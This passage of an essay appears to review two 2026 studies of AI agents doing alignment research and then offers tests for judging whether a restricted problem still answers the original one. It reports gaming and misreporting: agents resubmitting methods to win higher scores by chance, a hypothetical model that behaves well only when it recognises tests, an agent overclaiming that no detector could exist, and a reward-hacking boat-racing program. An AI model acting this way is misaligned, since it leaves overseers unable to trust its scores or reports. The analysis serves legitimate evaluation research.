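The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this number over three to five benchmarks, which rewards methods that work on every benchmark. A method that achieves 90% on one benchmark and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%, and a method with no improvement on one of the benchmarks gets zero.

| Check | Result | What it leaves open |
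|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks that the agents optimized | Scores rose for all ten failures | Behaviour outside the benchmarks' definitions |
| A benchmark the agents never saw | The top method beat the untrained model on all ten | Whether the gains survive extensive further training |
| Petri, an automated audit that stages conversations of up to five turns | Less misbehaviour in almost every comparison | Failures that appear only over days of work |
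| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The gains remained | Much larger differences in size |
| Maths, general knowledge and following instructions | The reported methods passed | Every other ability |

The results from the unseen benchmark and the audit are good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single benchmark, the gains did not generalize.

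The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

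In another experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the agents optimized for the Petri audit itself, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

Each failure also has a narrower definition than its name suggests. Sycophancy here means abandoning the truth to agree with a user's stated belief, which excludes flattering someone about a bad poem. Chen and colleagues say that the benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

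Somebody still has to judge what the scores imply about safety, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that undetected errors are most dangerous at this step. Suppose ten tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it once in ten billion times. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognizes tests and behaves well only during them, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Optimizing research for human approval adds to the problem, because the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

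### When nobody supplies the score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave open questions to agents based on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the characters that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to write a paper. Researchers who had written the corresponding original then graded each paper from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

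The agents handled the engineering well, including hundreds of hours of GPU computing, but they gave up their best ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on characters had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The agent working on the detector tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". The agent had raised the same objection in its final review of its own paper, noting that the failure of six statistics doesn't rule out another one working. Kirgis and colleagues had required a paper and given the agent no way to report that it had failed, which may have encouraged it to switch from building a detector to arguing that none could exist.

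This study is also limited, since it covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and are among the study's co-authors. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A second run on the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had similar problems, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

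Both studies used the same model, so the contrast suggests that having a score explains much of the difference in results. It doesn't prove this, because the tasks differed in other ways and Chen and colleagues could pick the best of many attempts. We might try to supply the missing score by having another AI review the papers. The agents' built-in reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer recognized this or would have rejected any paper.

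### Telling a useful restriction from a change of subject

Any restriction replaces the original problem with a different one, so replacement alone isn't an objection to adding a restriction. The following tests can help show whether solving the new problem still helps with the original.

1. **Imagine a perfect score and list what would still be unknown.** OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. A perfect score would have left open whether it could race at all. If the list contains the thing we wanted to know, the restriction has changed the subject.

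2. **Fix the restriction before seeing the results.** Researchers may narrow a question when they learn that it was too broad, but they should then report an answer to the narrower question. The agent that couldn't find a detector instead claimed to have settled whether one could exist.

3. **Keep a check that played no part in finding the answer.** The unseen benchmark did this for Chen and colleagues, and the opponent's replies do it in chess. For the commuter, it could be her behaviour on days when the museum is closed.

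4. **Loosen the restriction and see what survives.** Add a benchmark with a different definition, a larger model or a new kind of person. A result that disappears was about the restriction.

5. **Ask the people who had the problem.** The original authors could tell that a paper had not answered their question. For a wicked problem, this means asking more than one group, since whoever sets the score may be the only one satisfied with it.

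Comparing two policies in an unchanged environment passes the first test if people are Boltzmann-rational, because every reward function that fits gives the same answer. Predicting what someone will do next does not pass if the question was what they value. A perfect forecast that a smoker will buy cigarettes tomorrow would not show whether he wants help to quit.
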